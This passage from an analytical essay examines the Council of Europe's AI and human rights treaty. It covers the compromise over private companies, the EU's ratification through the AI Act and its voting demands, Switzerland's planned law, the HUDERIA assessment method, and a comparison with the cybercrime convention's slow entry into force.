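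A Conference of the Parties, made up of government representatives, follows up on the treaty. It can discuss how parties apply the text, recommend interpretations and hold public hearings. It cannot penalise anyone, and parties must settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means they both accept. In Abbott and colleagues' terms, the treaty is high in obligation and low in precision and delegation. Its most exact duty on governments is in Article 24, which requires each to report to the Conference within two years of becoming a party.

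### Private companies and the price of a wider membership

The choice over companies was a compromise reached in the negotiations. The first draft that the Council of Europe published, in January 2023, covered both public and private actors. The United States wanted to exclude private companies unless a state opted to include them, and other governments from outside the EU were sympathetic. The European Commission wanted companies covered, as they would be under the AI Act. The final wording requires every party to do something about private companies but lets each decide what.

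According to Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)*, the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly objected before the treaty's adoption that the draft did not cover public and private actors equally, and called on member states to apply the treaty fully to companies when they ratified it. The Assembly, which brings together members of national parliaments, gives only an opinion on such texts, so its objection did not prevent adoption.

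Negotiators had a reason to care about governments outside Europe. GPPi, a Berlin think tank that studied the talks, points out that non-member states can join Council of Europe conventions, so a regional organisation can develop legal standards with global reach. An AI treaty without the United States would cover few of the largest developers.

Thomas Schneider, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the negotiations, defended the treaty as a principle-based framework that countries with different legal traditions can adapt, in a speech summarised in Digital Watch's *Building Trusted AI at Scale Cities Startups & Digital Sovereignty*. This flexibility is an advantage, since American, Japanese and Norwegian law protect people from companies in very different ways. It also means that two parties can both comply even if one protects people far less than the other.

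In return for the concession, the negotiators got signatures from five of the eleven participating states outside the Council of Europe. Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru have not signed, and none of the five has ratified. This fits well with Raustiala's argument that governments weaken a text's substance to make it binding. But the treaty has far fewer members than the New Delhi Declaration, which 90 states endorsed, so weaker substance has not yet brought wide membership. A stricter treaty might have had fewer still, and nobody can tell how many of the 20 states would have signed one.

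### The EU ratified a treaty that it already obeyed

The EU ratified the treaty twenty months after signing it. The European Parliament gave its consent in March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). National ministers approved the decision on 21 April.

Under Article 3 of that decision, the EU will implement the treaty "exclusively" through the AI Act and other EU law. The Council of the European Union notes that the treaty's scope and substance largely coincide with the Act's. EU negotiators had agreed on the Act in December 2023, five months before the Council of Europe adopted the treaty. Without the treaty, EU governments would still be doing what they now do under the Act, such as naming supervisory authorities and restricting social scoring.

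The treaty could still matter in Europe by making the AI Act harder to repeal. If a later majority in Brussels wanted to abolish people's right to complain about a public body's AI system, opponents could cite an international obligation. This protection is limited, because a much weaker law could also satisfy the treaty. In November 2025, while the EU was preparing to ratify, the Commission proposed postponing the Act's duties for high-risk systems. The treaty sets no date by which such rules must apply, so it gave opponents of the delay little basis for objecting.

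Ministers paid closer attention to votes and want the EU to have 27 in the Conference of the Parties, one for each member state. If the treaty entered into force with the EU and four states, the EU would hold 27 of 31 votes. Even if all 20 signatory states joined, it would hold 27 of 47, still a majority. The parties have to adopt the voting rules by consensus, so any one of them could block this. If the EU does not get 27 votes, the Commission should propose letting member states join alongside it, which would add many more parties.

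The same decision tells the Commission to avoid discussing or taking any position on national security in the Conference. Parties need not apply the treaty to national security activities, but they promise that those activities will respect international law. The EU, which wants the most votes in the Conference, has therefore decided in advance not to ask whether other parties keep that promise.

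### Laws and methods that followed

Switzerland is the clearest case of a government changing its law because of the treaty. In February 2025 the Swiss government announced that it would ratify and told its departments to draft the necessary legal changes, with a bill ready for public consultation by the end of 2026. The government gives the treaty as the reason for the bill, and the AI Act doesn't require one because Switzerland is outside the EU. The government described this approach as an alternative to copying the AI Act, and it wants rules for particular sectors where possible. The treaty may therefore have led to a narrower law than Switzerland would otherwise have written, or to a law where there would have been none. Either way, it shaped the government's plans, and few of the non-binding texts can be shown to have done the same in a country that did not sponsor them.

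Other cases offer weaker evidence that the treaty changed state behavior. When its drafting committee met in November 2025, one agenda item covered signatures and domestic developments relevant to implementation. The Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2025) records only one contribution under that item, from the EU, which described its ratification procedure. Under another item, Israel reported a new national AI directorate and guidance for the public sector "aligned with human rights, democracy and the rule of law". The phrase echoes the treaty's title, but the Israeli delegation did not give the treaty as the reason. Italy reported a new AI law, but it was also working to meet an AI Act deadline.

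The Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026) shows that by April 2026 Moldova, Canada and Israel were reporting efforts to speed up ratification and adapt their domestic frameworks, but it gives no details of the adaptations. Canada's changes are likely to be small, because its government had said in June 2025 that it would not pursue comprehensive AI regulation alone.

Bosnia and Herzegovina is the only state to have ratified the treaty, and it seems to have done so as part of a routine batch of ratifications. Its government decided in 2025 to join and assigned the signing to the human rights ministry (Council of Ministers of Bosnia and Herzegovina, *Councill of Ministers of Bosnia and Herzegovina Holds Its 81 Session*, 2025). On the day it ratified the treaty, it also ratified conventions on trafficking in human organs and on protecting lawyers. The country is a candidate for EU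 membership and has good reasons to join European conventions whatever it plans to do about AI.

Most of the visible activity concerns HUDERIA, a method for assessing how an AI system could affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The drafting committee adopted it in 2024, and the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Platform II Advances Practical Approaches to AI Risk and Governance* describes it as supporting the treaty's implementation. Ukraine has tried it with start-ups in a government test programme. About 90 officials, from justice ministries to security services, attended a training course in Strasbourg in June 2025. Several delegations there were new to both the method and the treaty's logic. Local authorities from 18 countries attended a separate course in Paris in November 2026.

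The treaty is not in force, but it has already produced soft law. When delegates discussed adding detailed questionnaires to HUDERIA, they recalled its "non-binding and inspirational character" and adopted the questionnaires as a "non-legally binding" tool. The committee now in charge had to finish two further parts by 31 December 2026 and adopted both in October, according to the Council of Europe (2026). Ministers also chose a non-binding instrument to implement Article 20, on teaching people about AI. Eunews (2026) reported in September that they would use a recommendation to all 46 member states.

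Like UNESCO's readiness assessments, HUDERIA came from a secretariat with a mandate and a budget, and the Council of Europe could have written it without a treaty. The treaty probably helped get justice ministries and regulators to take the training seriously, because many expected to need it once their states were bound. That effect would fade if ratifications stopped. The organisation's internal auditors have been evaluating its work on AI, including the treaty and HUDERIA, and their findings might show whether officials use the method after the training.

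### Patience and its costs

The Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime opened for signature in Budapest in November 2001. Like the AI treaty, it needed five ratifications, and it entered into force in July 2004, after about 31 months. The AI treaty would have taken about as long if it entered into force on 1 April 2027. Papua New Guinea joined the cybercrime treaty in May 2026 and Kazakhstan in October, almost 25 years after it opened. Few people would expect governments to still be endorsing the Bletchley Declaration 25 years after its adoption.

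The comparison is too favorable to the AI treaty in one respect, because joining the cybercrime convention brings more practical benefits. Governments that join that convention must criminalize specific acts and help each other obtain electronic evidence, so each new member immediately gains something from the others. Members of the AI treaty gain a seat at the Conference of the Parties and a good reputation. A police force has a practical reason to want its government in the cybercrime convention, but it is harder to say which ministry would press for the AI treaty.

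Treaties also tend to survive changes of government because leaving takes a formal act that opponents can contest. But a party can withdraw from this one with a little over three months' notice, compared with a year or more for UNESCO. The case for patience depends more on the difficulty of reversing domestic law. Once Switzerland has passed its law, a future government would have to repeal it through parliament, even if the country left the treaty.

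However, the treaty process has already taken a long time. The OECD's experts wrote their principles in four meetings, and the OECD Council has since revised them twice. The Council of Europe's work is in its eighth year. Updating the treaty will also be slow, because every party must accept an amendment. The update to the organisation's data protection convention has taken years. Governments agreed on the modernised version in 2018, and Moldova was still ratifying it in May 2026.

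The delay before the treaty takes effect does damage that governments can't undo later. AI models have changed more since September 2024 than the treaty's drafters could have planned for, and in those two years the rules that most affected developers came from the EU, China and a few American states. The treaty's defenders can reply that a text about remedies, complaints and public authorities goes out of date slowly, because a person wrongly refused a benefit needs the same protection whatever model made the decision. This is probably the strongest argument for the treaty, but the treaty doesn't protect anyone yet. Even if it enters into force next April, the first national reports may not arrive until spring 2029, ten years after the work began.
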